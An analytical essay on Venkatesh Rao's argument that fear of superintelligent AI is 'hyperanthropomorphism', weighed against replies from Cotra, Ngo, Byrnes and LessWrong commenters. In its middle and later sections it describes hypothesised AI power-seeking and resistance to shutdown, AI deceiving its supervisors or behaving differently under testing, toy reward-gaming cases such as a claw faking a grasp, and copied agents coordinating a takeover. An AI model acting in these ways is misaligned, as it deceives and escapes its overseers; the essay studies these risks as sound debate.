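# Venkatesh Rao's critique of AI doom and "hyperanthropomorphism"

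## Venkatesh Rao and the AI fears he rejects

Venkatesh Rao is an essayist and management consultant who trained as an engineer. He thinks the fear that artificial intelligence will overpower or exterminate humanity is nonsense in the philosophical sense, because the sentences expressing it read smoothly but mean nothing definite. He argues this most fully in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, an essay published in August 2022. He coined "hyperanthropomorphism" to describe attributing to machines "super" versions of traits that people loosely perceive in themselves. He does worry about AI as he worries about bridges and chemical pollution, and he expects normal engineering practice to cope with risks of that kind.

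Rao received his doctorate from the University of Michigan in 2003. Devcon's *Venkatesh Rao*, a speaker biography from an Ethereum blockchain conference, lists his subject as aerospace engineering, while the Berggruen Institute's *Venkatesh Rao* lists it as systems and control theory, the mathematics of tasks such as keeping an aircraft on course, which aerospace engineers also study. He has worked for himself since 2011, the year he published his first book, *Tempo*, on time and decision-making. Therrien (2021), in *Interview with Venkatesh Rao*, describes him as applying his engineering training to the culture of technology and as a sought-after coach for executives at the companies he writes about. His blog, Ribbonfarm, ran from July 2007 to November 2024 and published 1,133 posts, including guest posts, according to Rao's *Ribbonfarm*. Alongside it he started a newsletter, first called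 Ribbonfarm Studio and now Contraptions, where most of his writing on AI has appeared.

### What the "doomers" argue

"Doomer" is internet slang for someone who is extremely pessimistic about the world's future, for example because of climate change, oil depletion or overpopulation. In discussions of AI, it means someone who thinks advanced AI will probably kill off humanity or take away its control over the future. Rao tends to write "scaremongers" or "singularitarians" instead, the latter after the "singularity", a supposed point at which machine progress escapes human control.

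Much of the worry about AI took shape in the rationalist community, a loose movement that grew up around a few blogs and aims to form truer beliefs and act on them more effectively. Its best-known forum is LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. The movement overlaps heavily with AI safety research and with effective altruism, whose followers try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Rao was still criticizing these circles in September 2026, when he published "EA Safety", a piece against effective altruists' handling of AI safety.

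Rao objects to the three main terms in the debate. *Alignment* is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. *Superintelligence* is a hypothetical AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. *AGI*, artificial general intelligence, is less demanding, and writers define it differently. *Responding to Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* (ukc10014, 2022), a reply to Rao on LessWrong, uses the AI researcher Richard Ngo's work as a guide. Ngo defines AGI as an artificial agent that uses general skills such as reasoning, memory and planning to match or beat people at a wide range of mental work, such as running a company, writing a program or formulating a new scientific theory.

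The standard argument for catastrophe, in rough form, starts with engineers building a system that plans and acts well across many kinds of task. They train it by rewarding good results, but its goals may only resemble the ones they intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and nobody able to switch the machine off. So a capable system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to gather power and resist correction, however dull the goal. The stock example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which therefore treats people who might stop it as obstacles.

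Ajeya Cotra and Ngo explained the mechanics of the argument in more detail in 2022, and ukc10014 summarises both. Cotra imagines a company that trains one large neural network on many different jobs, from software to forecasting, with human approval as the reward. Such broad training favours a system that plans far ahead, finds solutions its trainers did not think of, and forms a working model of the trainers themselves. Ngo divides the problem into phases. Early on, the network comes to represent the outcomes that earn high reward across many tasks. Later it learns enough about its own situation to score well in training while pursuing something else. Once humans can no longer keep up with supervising it, it may plan over longer periods and larger scales, and it may seek power. The later phases were reasoning about systems nobody had yet built. Only the first had concrete examples in 2022,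 such as a system in a toy environment that tried to deceive its human supervisor, and GPT-3, a language model, fitting its answers to what it had been told about the person asking.

Its proponents have since grown more confident. By 2024, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky also founded, had concluded that further AI development would lead to human extinction by default. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and the institute's president, Nate Soares, published a bestselling book for general readers arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

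This reasoning is about goals and abilities and doesn't depend on consciousness. ukc10014 points out that neither Cotra nor Ngo appeals to sentience, consciousness or experience. A commenter on LessWrong's link to the essay, *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, gave up on it early for the same reason, finding it preoccupied with consciousness, "which just has very little to do with AI fears" of the kind that forum discusses. Ngo defines a "goal" without reference to inner life, as whatever internal representation of outcomes tracks high reward across tasks. Rao could object, on grounds separate from whether machines have feelings, that a word applied to thermostats, people and imaginary gods no longer means anything.

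### "There is no AI alignment problem"

Rao was a sceptic long before 2022. By his own account, he had followed the AGI debate for about 15 years when he posted the Twitter thread *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism* (Rao, 2021) on 15 June 2021. The flat denial in this heading comes from that thread, which he has since collected with his other tweets in an online book. He compares his periodic restatements of disbelief to reminding his extended family that he is not religious.

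Rao denies only that keeping a superintelligence on our side is a real problem. A few tweets later, he allows that "alignment" can also refer to practical matters, such as biased outputs and systems whose decisions nobody can explain. He calls the ethics of these matters important, but thinks ordinary risk management, extended a little, already covers them.

Rao argues that AGI is not a well-posed concept, because nobody has defined it exactly enough for questions about it to have answers. Computer science does have one exact notion of generality. A universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, can compute anything that is computable. He thinks AGI enthusiasts use the prestige of that result to support claims about "intelligence", which has no comparable definition. He also accuses them of a motte-and-bailey fallacy. They defend the modest claim that AI is improving,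 he says, while relying on the bolder claim that the improvements add up to a general mind. He compares this to expecting better and better aeroplanes to converge on a time machine.

The comparison with a time machine is a bit unfair, because nobody has ever seen one, whereas people do run companies and formulate theories. On a definition like Ngo's, humans are an existing example of what an AI would have to match. Rao partly anticipates this by adding that he does not believe humans are general intelligences either. But then the two sides mean different things by "general". If it means unlimited competence, Rao is probably right that nothing has it, but the argument for catastrophe does not require it. A machine that could do most of what skilled people do, and had its own goals, would be enough to worry about.

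In the thread, Rao presents as new the observation that the people who believe most firmly in superintelligence also tend to be convinced that they are the smartest people around. He thinks the two beliefs are connected. Someone who has done well by being clever, in a civilisation that happens to reward cleverness, is tempted to mistake that local and temporary arrangement for the direction of the universe, and then to fear that a machine will get there first. He writes that "Top dogs always fight imaginary gods", and suspects the same vanity behind their interest in living forever. In response, he points to the sad or unimpressive lives of IQ record-holders, which suggest to him that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns even among humans. He jokes at his own expense that he is good at drawing two-by-two diagrams but does not lie awake over the ultimate world-destroying one.

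This may well be right as psychology, and it is a decent reason to look twice at any argument that flatters the people who make it. But it cannot show that the argument is wrong, because who holds a belief and what they gain from it do not settle whether it is true. A physicist's vanity about physics had no bearing on whether the atom bomb would work. The same suspicion also applies to the other side, since an engineer who coaches technology executives has his own reasons to conclude that engineering has matters under control.

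Rao's remark about diminishing returns is stronger because evidence could support or undermine it, but the evidence he offers is weak. People with very high IQs represent a narrow range of human brains, each with one body and one career, so their lives tell us little about software that its owners can copy and speed up.

### Borrowed time instead of superintelligence

A month before the thread, in "Superhistory, Not Superintelligence" (May 2021), Rao had proposed replacing the idea of superintelligence with "Artificial Time", which treats AI as a stock of experience that people can attach to their own minds.

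Rao starts from a 2009 Google paper, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, and concludes from it that simple algorithms with more data beat complicated algorithms with less. Cheap storage made the data available, and neural networks provided the algorithms, which are short programs for what they accomplish. On this view, the intelligence has moved from the code into the digested data. Machines can also pool raw experience in a way that humans cannot. A reader of Rao's essay gets his conclusions, filtered through his limits as a writer, but cannot combine the decades of experience behind them with their own. A fleet of self-driving cars learns from every mile that any of them drives.

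The second ingredient is that training a model takes enormous computers, but using the finished model takes far less computing power, sometimes no more than a phone's. So one person at a desk can use centuries of experience accumulated in a data centre.

Sometimes a person can draw on a machine's experience without having the machine present. Rao's example is Magnus Carlsen, who beat Viswanathan Anand at chess in 2013. Carlsen was 21 years younger, so experience should have favoured Anand. But Carlsen had grown up playing against chess programs, and Rao, who admits he is no chess player and relies on the commentary, thinks Carlsen was in effect the older of the two. He suggests an age of 200. In chess, a "centaur" is a team of human and computer, and on Rao's account Carlsen is a latent centaur because he has already absorbed the computer's experience.

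Rao then applies the idea to himself. He was 46, and a language model has been trained on far more text than he could read in a thousand years. He thinks that if he connected himself in the right way to a writing assistant built on such a model, he would in effect add a thousand borrowed years to his own 46 and write like a 1,046-year-old, even if a good deal were lost in the connection.

The sum is simple because Rao invented the inputs. He writes, "I made up my numbers earlier obviously, for rhetorical effect". He thinks somebody could conceivably work out a systematic way to measure "centaur age", but he does not try. His other figures are equally loose. He estimates that the average person in history contributed perhaps five minutes of new information, and that all of human history, without the repetition, comes to tens of thousands of years' worth. Roughly a hundred billion people have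 lived, so five minutes each would come to about 950,000 years, more than ten times his total.

Rao's metaphor has some merit, even though its arithmetic is loose. It explains why a program can draw on an astonishing amount of text and still be a tool, and it describes the benefit as a user would experience it. Rao says that years of Google searches have left him feeling older than his father, who was 83, but no smarter.

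It is much less clear that the metaphor removes the danger. Rao accepts in this essay that machines outgrow the human biases in their data, learn from playing against themselves, and increasingly make decisions in domains where people have no experience to contribute. He also thinks slowing them down to the speed of human institutions would defeat the purpose of having them. Somebody who fears superintelligence could accept all of this and reply that an agent with ten thousand years of experience and its own goals is exactly the problem. The borrowed-time metaphor depends on the assumption that the experience always belongs to a human borrower, with no agent on the machine's side to use it, and Rao needed a separate argument for that assumption.

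### The essay of August 2022

"Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism" was his attempt at one. Rao published it between 6 and 21 August 2022. *August 2022 Core Dump* (Rao, 2022), dated 6 August, comes two issues before the essay in the newsletter's running order (Rao, *Sitemap*). LessWrong's link to the essay, *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* (2022), is dated 21 August. Rao was publishing about one issue a week, so the last few days of that range are the most likely.

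He now files the essay, along with "Superhistory, Not Superintelligence", as a research note in a series called "Mediocre Computing". In *Mediocre Computing*, Rao says the series aims to develop a single theory of AI, cryptocurrency, robotics and the metaverse. The essay is not a chapter of that theory, since it appeared more than three months before the opening instalment, "The Dawn of Mediocre Computing", of 3 December 2022. In *State of the Studio 2022*, Rao (2022) counted two proper parts at the end of the year and ten older pieces that he had "retconned" into the series, meaning he added them after the fact.

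Rao says he wrote the essay because he often states his view of AI fears, not always politely, and walks away from many conversations about them. He decided to document at least a skeleton of his argument, giving the other side the most generous reading he could manage. He concedes that his own model of AI as time might also be philosophical nonsense, though of a different kind.

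## The argument that fear of superintelligence is nonsense, and the replies

Rao never lists his premises, and he takes in dragons, ghosts and a superintelligent shade of blue on the way to his conclusion. Stripped down, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In popular talk about AI, words such as "consciousness" and "general intelligence" have such loose meanings that claims made with them are neither true nor false.
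2. The words still gesture at something real, which is having an inner experience.
3. So a "super" being is a coherent idea only if the being has an inner experience and if, in addition, that experience gives it a better grip on reality than ours gives us.
4. People who fear AI argue about the better grip and never establish the experience.
5. An inner experience grows out of contact with a structured world. Text scraped from the internet isn't about anything, so a model trained on it has no such experience.
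6. An AI with a body and a place in the world might have one, but a "super" version is about as likely as ghosts.

He concludes that a special fear of today's AI, or of anything extrapolated from it, has no object.

### Pseudo-traits and inner experience

Rao calls the words in the first premise "pseudo-traits" and lists five: sentience, consciousness, intentionality, self-awareness and general intelligence. He takes the phrase "philosophical nonsense" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle and illustrates it with the sentence "water is triangular". He compares pseudo-traits to the dragons on old sea charts. A sailor who prepares for dragons might pack a spear and a spell. The spear may happen to work on sharks, but Rao thinks AI alignment is like the spell, which will do nothing.

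Rao exempts some philosophers from this criticism. He thinks Ned Block writes usefully about consciousness and Michael Bratman about intention, because they use those words in narrower senses than popular writers do. He compares them to the alchemists who managed to do real chemistry.

Rao replaces the pseudo-traits with "SIILTBness", his abbreviation for there being "something it is like to be" an entity. The phrase comes from Thomas Nagel, who asked what it is like for a bat to be a bat, as opposed to what it would be like for a person to be one. Rao imagines a helmet that turns sonar into pressure on the scalp. It would give the wearer a slight feel for bat perception, but the wearer would still have human memories. He assumes that every animal at least as complex as a salamander has some inner experience, and admits that the line is arbitrary.

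### The salamander made of silicon

For the sake of argument, Rao accepts "Strong AI", here meaning the view that computation alone can produce experience, though he doesn't believe it. He then tests whether a machine could qualify as having experience, using a thought experiment modelled on the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace its planks one by one.

In one thought experiment, surgeons replace a salamander's neurons, one at a time, with silicon circuits that do the same job. The result is a robot salamander, A, with no living brain cells. Engineers also build a second robot, B, to the same design but all at once. A and B behave alike. Perhaps the surgery slowly killed the animal and both robots are "zombies", the philosophers' term for things that behave like conscious creatures but experience nothing. Perhaps only A has experiences, or perhaps both do.

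Rao finds none of these answers satisfactory. But anyone who insists that A must be a zombie has to explain why replacing a neuron with a working equivalent would end the experience. Rao can't think of a reason why it must or why it can't, so he accepts that a computer might have an inner experience at the salamander's level.

Rao chose a salamander because, he says, experience has little or nothing to do with how intelligent a creature is. But if a dim animal can have a rich enough inner life to count, he has conceded that experience doesn't require much ability, which raises the question of whether a machine could be very able and experience nothing. Rao rules this out mostly by definition, when he says that "intelligence" needs an entity there is something it is like to be.

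### The bus timetable

Rao thinks his opponents arrive at the idea of superintelligence by extrapolating from a measurable ability. In his account, they see that a program can think thirty moves ahead in a game where a person can think only two. Since thinking ahead is part of intelligence, they conclude that the program is becoming superintelligent and that its other mental traits must be growing too. His example is AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself.

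Rao argues that if looking 1,000 moves ahead counts as intelligence, then a printed bus timetable is intelligent. The timetable "arguably thinks 1000 moves ahead" before the pattern repeats, and by the same standard it is smarter than anyone who can't memorise it.

The timetable example refutes anyone who measures intelligence by counting moves, but a commenter on LessWrong identified a problem with taking it further. When roadworks force buses to take a diversion, the timetable is wrong and cannot correct itself. It only records the results of planning that people at the bus company did earlier.

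Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) capture the difference in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, where they define a system as planning towards a goal if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. One of their examples is PlaNet, a program with three learned parts that estimate the current state of the environment, predict the next state after a given action, and predict the reward in each state. At every step, PlaNet generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts the total reward of each, and refines its plan. A closed road would change the predictions and therefore the plan. The timetable doesn't meet this definition, however many departures it lists.

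Rao makes a better point in a parenthesis in the same passage. Go is a closed world in which the map and the territory are the same. The program's picture of the board is never out of date, and the rules don't change. Skill at Go is therefore little evidence that a program could cope in a city. This is a sound warning about extrapolation, but it is a claim about how hard the real world is for machines to model. Experiments can settle that without anyone first deciding what it is like to be AlphaGo Zero.

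### Text that "isn't about anything"

Rao uses the example of a baby to explain how a mind comes to have inner experience. William James described the newborn's world as a "blooming, buzzing confusion". Over the first few years, this confusion separates into an "I" and everything else, and the child acquires maps of both and learns that some of the other things have minds. Rao calls the result *worldlike experience*. He thinks it develops because there is a real world to experience, with a structure the child can discover. For example, things within reach have depth that hands can feel, things further off shift predictably as the child moves, and the distant sky looks flat.

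Rao calls the scraped internet a junk-heap of recorded sensations and strings of text, and says it isn't *about* anything in the way that a baby's field of vision is about the world. He concludes that there is nothing it is like to be GPT-3 or the image generator DALL-E 2. At best, he allows, such a system has a dreamlike experience with some sense of time, from the order of its training data, but none of space or of its own body. He concedes that it might still be dangerous in the way a psychotic stranger with a brick is, though he calls that "sub" rather than "super".

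This premise looks weak even by the standards of 2022. People who live in the world wrote most of that text, and it describes the world, though indirectly. A deaf and blind person can learn a great deal about the sky by reading Braille. Cotra explains in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* why a program might do something similar. A model that has to predict only newspaper wedding announcements can get by on memorised phrases. One that has to predict text of every kind, very accurately, can't memorise it all, and crude statistics won't be accurate enough. Training therefore pushes it towards more general principles, such as how objects behave, what causes what and how people react. It was an open question whether any given model had learned such principles, and researchers have since looked inside models to find out.

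Another objection from LessWrong was that the internet also carries live data from webcams, seismographs and satellites, so a system connected to it could follow events in more places than any human can. This doesn't apply to GPT-3, which learned from stored text, but it makes "internet data" much harder to distinguish from contact with the world.

Rao's solution, an AI with a body, creates another difficulty for his argument. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes pointed out to him that people build robots. Rao's case for not worrying then has to depend on a separate claim, that extra computing power soon stops making an agent more powerful in the world.

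### Does danger need experience?

Even if Rao is right that language models have no inner experience, he still has to show that they therefore can't be dangerous agents, and he argues for this step less than for any other. He seems to think that words like "goal" only apply when there is somebody to have the goal. He compares a superintelligent GPT to Douglas Adams's joke about a superintelligent shade of the colour blue, which makes grammatical sense but involves nobody who could be intelligent.

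Yet Rao allows an exception. He says that when he sets his thermostat to 68°F, he is, in a meaningful sense, aligning the "intentions" of a very simple intelligence with his own. Few people think there is something it is like to be a thermostat. If it can pursue a temperature without an inner life, PlaNet can pursue a reward without one, and Rao would need to say at what point between a thermostat and a god the idea stops making sense. He says only that people slide from one to the other without noticing.

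"Worldlike experience" also combines two things that may be separable. One is the feeling of being someone. The other is a structure made up of a boundary between oneself and one's surroundings, a map of each, and a model of other people's minds. An agent plainly needs much of the structure to act well in the world, but the essay doesn't show that it needs the feeling. Ned Block, whom Rao praises, drew much the same distinction in 1995. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI agents, explains that Block's "phenomenal" consciousness is Nagel's something-it-is-like, while "access" consciousness means that information is available for reasoning and for controlling action. Fears about AI concern access consciousness.

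A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum went further and argued that powerful search is dangerous even without anything resembling a mind. Evolution has no feelings or intentions, yet it occasionally produces a virus that brings human societies to a halt. Viruses rarely wipe out their hosts because they need them to replicate. The commenter wrote that if evolution were free of this constraint and a thousand times faster, we would all be dead within months.

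The commenter then imagines a computer that searches for robot designs by brute force. It simulates each design's effect on the world and keeps whichever comes closest to a target. The winning designs would be extremely good at reaching the target, including by persuading people to build them. The computer performs 10^100,000 operations, which the commenter knows is absurd, and intelligence is presented as the way to use fewer. The commenter defines it as efficient search, measured by how many bits of evidence the searcher needs to find what it is looking for.

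A bit here is one yes-or-no answer that rules out half the remaining designs. If only one in about a million designs works, 20 such answers are enough to find it, whereas trying designs one by one would take hundreds of thousands of attempts on average. An engineer who can rule out all but a thousand in advance needs only 10 answers. This definition of intelligence uses no pseudo-trait and applies equally to people, programs and natural selection.

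The search reply refutes the inference from "no experience" to "no danger", but it is weaker against the rest of Rao's position. The imaginary computer has a perfect simulation of the world, which is exactly what Rao thinks a machine would lack, and defining efficient search doesn't explain how to get such a simulation. Viruses are also a danger that public health officials already know about, so Rao could accept the whole example and classify it as an ordinary risk.

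*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) makes a more limited case for connecting experience with danger. It recommends AI that is provably without consciousness, partly for safety. A system that knew it felt nothing would have less reason to mind being shut down. One that believed its own experiences mattered more than ours might conclude, on utilitarian grounds, that it ought to replace us. So an inner life, or the belief in one, might add motives. The paper still accepts that alignment and safety problems would remain without it. For example, a system's incentive to avoid being switched off comes from having a goal, not from feeling anything.

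### Does the argument reach the careful versions?

Rao says he is mainly answering informal talk, which he puts at "about 90%" of popular discussion of AI. He gives no source for the figure and quotes none of the people he has in mind, but such talk did exist. Earlier that summer, a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, had made headlines by announcing that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. Rao concludes, however, that there are "no good reasons to fear either the journey or destination" in any exotic new way. That conclusion also dismisses the more careful arguments, which a rebuttal of informal talk doesn't refute.

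ukc10014, in the LessWrong reply, took up that remaining tenth, using Ajeya Cotra's and Richard Ngo's work from 2022. The reply treats Rao's inner experience as a wider and more confusing version of a plainer question, whether current AIs understand anything. Could a language model that reads of someone's death go to a florist's website, pay with its owner's card and have flowers sent to the family? Would it know that flowers are the usual thing, or would it commission a mausoleum? One can find out by trying. ukc10014 grants that a system with a poor grasp of the physical world might run into obstacles it couldn't get past, but adds that it could still break things on the way.

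The term most likely to alarm Rao is "situational awareness", which sounds like another name for self-awareness. Cotra uses it for a group of skills, such as predicting oneself as distinct from the rest of the world and knowing who has power over one. On her scale, characters in video games have none. GPT-3 could name the company that made it but couldn't reliably predict text describing its own design. A dog that steals food when nobody is looking has more, and a schoolchild has more still. Ngo and colleagues say that the skill can be tested from behaviour and has nothing to do with awareness in the philosophical sense. In a later revision, they report that GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about such things as its own architecture and training. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a 2025 survey, notes that even a wholly unconscious system could be a risk if it can tell when people are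 monitoring it and adapt.

They treat goals in the same way, and give examples from toy experiments. In one, a program was rewarded for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. There were more boxes than keys during training, so picking up keys was always useful. When the experimenters provided more keys than boxes, the program went on expertly collecting keys it had no use for. In another, people watching through a camera rewarded a program for grasping a ball with a claw. It learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, so that it looked as if it was grasping the ball. Both results can be explained without supposing that the programs wanted anything. Both cases were harmless, and ukc10014 has some sympathy for outsiders who can't see the danger in such examples.

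Rao could fairly reply that even the careful writers sometimes personify AI. Cotra calls her imaginary AI "Alex". She likens it to an English student who knows which political opinions the professor rewards in essays, and to a young lawyer who knows that drinking with colleagues helps with promotion. The early steps of her argument hold without the personification. Human evaluators make systematic mistakes, and training strengthens whatever earns their approval, so it will sometimes strengthen behaviour that exploits those mistakes. The last step, in which many copies of Alex seize control, is less convincing without the personification. It requires a system whose aims stay fixed over long periods and across new circumstances, which is easier to believe in when the system has a name and is compared to a person with a career.

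Yudkowsky and Soares, who are among the most pessimistic writers, also have an answer to this. According to *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a sceptical blog post about their book, they accept that AI has no wants but argue that one can reason about it as though it did. People often do this with chess programs. Saying that a program "wants to trade queens" is a good way to predict its moves and doesn't imply that it has feelings. It is fair to question whether this shorthand predicts well outside games, but even if its predictions were false, they would not be meaningless.

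### Human words for machines

On the habit of speech itself, Rao has good evidence on his side. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how often computer scientists write about their systems as if they were people. They used a tool called AnthroScore, which hides the name of the system in a sentence and has a small language model estimate which pronoun fits the gap. The score is

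$$A = \log \frac{P(\text{he}) + P(\text{she})}{P(\text{it})}$$

so anything above zero means that a human pronoun fits better. They counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if at least one sentence scored above zero.

Among 158,847 computer science papers posted online in 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 34% to 40%. For papers about large language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. In an older archive of computational linguistics papers, it rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022. Research on interpretability, ethics and dialogue had the highest rates in that archive, and traditional subjects such as syntax had some of the lowest.

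The threshold is low, since one sentence about a model that "struggles" could be enough to count a whole abstract. A pronoun test also can't distinguish a convenient phrase from a belief, and it measures comparisons with people, not the "super" that Rao objects to. But Ibrahim and Cheng go beyond style and look at how such words shape research. Calling a fault "sycophancy", for instance, may lead engineers to try prompts about standing up for oneself, when they might do better to examine the training data. Instead of teaching machines human values, they suggest using control theory, Rao's old subject, to keep a system's outputs within set limits. They want to add such methods to the human-like ones, not replace them, because the human comparison has also produced useful techniques, such as having a model work through a problem step by step.

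Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, criticises AI safety research in much the same way as Rao. He wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the field has adopted "an unconditional anthropomorphism that approaches dogma". He means the assumption that any sufficiently capable problem-solver will resemble an animal, with one point of view and a drive to survive. Animals are like that because their ancestors had to stay alive to reproduce, and AI systems have no such ancestry. He points out that even the "rational agent" of economics and AI theory began as an idealised human being.

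Drexler reaches this view without any premise about inner experience, and he doesn't call the danger nonsense. According to *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, he accepts that agent-like systems are possible but denies that AI has to take that form to transform the world. Many specialised programs could share the planning, with none pursuing large aims of its own. Cotra knew of this proposal and set it aside because she expected that the simplest way to train a powerful model would produce a general planner. They disagree about what companies will find easiest and most profitable to build.

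## The claim that AI carries only ordinary engineering risks

Rao also makes an argument that could hold even if he is wrong about inner experience. He says AI can hurt people, but in ways engineers already know how to manage. Armed drones can kill, a diagnostic program can misread an X-ray, a faulty software update can disable a fleet of cars, and a trading algorithm can lose a fortune. Industries manage such risks through testing, safety margins, inspections and recalls. Rao sees aligning an AI as a more elaborate version of setting a thermostat.

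Rao never defines an ordinary engineering risk, but his examples range from car steering and bridges to chemical pollution, social media and nuclear weapons. The nuclear example is a problem for his argument. Keeping the peace between nuclear powers has taken treaties, deterrence and some luck, which is very different from how a highway department maintains bridges. If "ordinary" risks include nuclear weapons, then AI could pose only ordinary risks and still be able to end civilisation.

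### Which technologies does AI resemble?

In the LessWrong reply, ukc10014 draws different lessons from Rao's examples. Bridges are an old technology and mostly fail one at a time, barring an earthquake or a bad batch of concrete. Steering systems and thermostats are simple feedback devices, and their manufacturers have long experience with recalls and lawsuits. But a bad update sent to every Tesla at once could kill people in several countries on the same day. In 2022, ukc10014 described nuclear weapons and drones as things that people aim at other people. For the most part, experts understand these dangers and the damage stays in one place. None of the examples involves software that tries to deceive or defeat its own users.

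Deception matters so much because engineers learn from failure. After two Comet airliners broke up in 1954, investigators put a fuselage in a water tank and pressurised it repeatedly until the metal gave way. Being tested did not change how the metal behaved, but a program that can distinguish a test from real use might pass the test and fail in service. Cotra adds, in a point ukc10014 takes up, that companies have a strong incentive to fix the errors they can see, and may do so without finding a less visible and more serious one. Each round of repairs would then make the product look safer without showing whether it is. In 2022 this was mostly a prediction, supported by a few toy examples.

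ukc10014 also doubts that there would always be a second try. Companies might deploy a misaligned AI so widely that its first serious failure left no chance to recover, a feature that only nuclear weapons, among Rao's examples, perhaps share. But ukc10014 presents this as a possibility and allows that large, survivable failures might come first and provoke a strong response from regulators. A lot depends on that order. If the early failures are visible and limited, Rao's engineers have something to work with.

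ukc10014, who had worked in financial markets for 18 years, considers trading algorithms the closest match on the list and widens the example to the firms that run them. Even senior managers often can't see how such a firm reaches its decisions. The firms operate across many countries and are tied together by contracts and collateral, so trouble in one can surface much later in another. Outsiders pay for much of the damage, as they did after 2008. Traders who live on annual bonuses have reason to work around the rules to hit whatever number sets the bonus, much as a program may learn to maximize the measure its trainers reward. ukc10014 expects competition to push companies into deploying capable AI in similar conditions, where many networked systems are similar enough to coordinate.

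The 2008 crash shows that a familiar kind of danger can still be badly managed. Banks had large departments of risk managers using the established methods of their profession, and those methods failed when they were needed. Rao could still find some support in the comparison, because the world recovered and regulators made banks hold more capital.

ukc10014 thinks governing AI is more like dealing with Covid-19 or computer viruses than regulating bridges. A country can regulate its own bridges, and engineers agree on what makes them fall down, but no country can deal with a pandemic alone, and experts may disagree about the danger while it grows. AI researchers could still be arguing over the risk when the systems arrive, and companies with money at stake would have reason to interpret the uncertainty optimistically. Rao had already used Covid-19 to make the opposite point in the comments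 under his essay.

### The exchange under the essay

The exchange started on LessWrong, where Steven Byrnes compared Rao's essay to a familiar bad argument. In that argument, a sceptic says that current language models won't lead to AGI, concludes that worrying is silly, and then describes another line of research that will lead to it. Rao had allowed that an AI with a body might become a real agent, and Byrnes asked why that was reassuring. Only paying subscribers could comment on Rao's newsletter, so another reader copied the question there.

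Byrnes asked whether Rao thought that nobody would ever build such an AI, that it wouldn't want to crush humanity, or that it wouldn't be able to. Byrnes disagreed with all three claims. He argued that "never" is a very long time and that nobody had solved the alignment problem. As for ability, he expected engineers to eventually run something equivalent to the brain of the mathematician John von Neumann at 100 times the speed, and he thought there could be billions of copies with different skills.

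Rao accepted the point about "never" but replied that even his own route to a capable embodied AI was full of very unlikely steps. He said that any AI with a full inner experience, gained through a body and a place in the world, would automatically have properties that made alignment a matter of normal risk management. He did not say what those properties were. Aligning such an AI, he said, would be closer to "aligning" with sharks or the virus that causes Covid-19.

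Rao spent more of the reply on ability. He thought his opponents assume that more computing power makes an agent more powerful without limit, until it is as far beyond people as people are beyond viruses, though he added that people aren't doing so well against viruses. Rao thinks the difficulty lies in dealing with reality, and that more computing does little to reduce it. An agent with 100 times a human's computing power would not be 100 times as effective, he said, because the returns level off and humans are already close to that point. He suggested this may be partly why evolution has produced nothing smarter. He also objected to the phrase "instant self-replication", which seemed to him to assume that computers can spread through the universe like bacteria in a dish.

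Another commenter took this as a claim about ability and replied that an AI wouldn't need to be cleverer than a person to be dangerous, because speed, single-mindedness and cooperation with exact copies of itself would be enough. The commenter argued that individuals can't take over a government mainly because they can't organise enough other people without getting arrested, and that a program that copies itself doesn't have that problem. The commenter then described a very large computer attack that used only methods hackers already use, and called it a lower limit on what could go wrong.

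Rao said that every specific risk under discussion was well within the history of normal engineering risk management, as a natural extension of dealing with reactor meltdowns and toxic leaks. The commenter replied that humanity survives a meltdown and can then choose to act differently. If most of the world's computers stopped working, nobody could simply write an incident report. Governments license nuclear plants, but in 2022 they hardly recognised that a dangerous AI was possible. A laboratory that stopped to fix a problem might also lose its lead to one that didn't.

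By then Rao had called debate between the two schools "largely futile", about as useful as one between creationists and evolutionists. He said he had written the essay to mark the limits of his own interests, and was content for each school to go its own way. "Let the verdict of history be the judge", he wrote. His opponent objected that nobody would be left to hear the verdict if the pessimists were right.

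### How near the ceiling are we?

The saturation claim carries most of the weight in Rao's answer, and he gives no formula for it. A simple curve with the shape he describes would be

$$A(C) = A_{\max}\,\frac{C}{C+K}$$

where $A$ is an agent's power to get things done, $C$ is its computing power, $A_{\max}$ is the ceiling, and $K$ is the amount of computing that gets it halfway there. Suppose humans are at 90% of the ceiling. An agent with 100 times our computing power would then reach 99.9%, which makes it only about 11% more effective than we are. But suppose humans are at 1%. The same hundredfold increase would take the agent to about 50%, making it 50 times as effective. Both cases use the same curve, so it isn't enough for Rao to be right that returns diminish. He also has to be right about where humans are on it.

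Rao's evolutionary evidence for a nearby ceiling on useful intelligence is weak. A bigger brain needs more food and makes birth more dangerous, so evolution could stop enlarging brains long before extra thinking became useless, and a data centre has neither problem. Human history isn't evidence of a nearby ceiling either. People ten thousand years ago had much the same brains as people now, but they couldn't cure an infection or fly to the Moon. Rao could fairly reply that the difference came from tools, institutions and accumulated knowledge, which is close to his own picture of AI as borrowed experience. But then an agent's power depends on much more than the computing inside one head, and software can use tools and accumulated knowledge too.

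Copying is a separate problem, because a limit on one agent's ability doesn't limit the number of agents. A million programs, each no more capable than a good engineer, would be a formidable workforce even if none of them could improve. Rao attacked the idea that programs would multiply by themselves, but, as ukc10014 noted, he didn't address the more likely case, in which companies and governments copy them for profit or military advantage. His only answer to the point about failures that allow no second try was to repeat that reactors and chemical plants are comparable.

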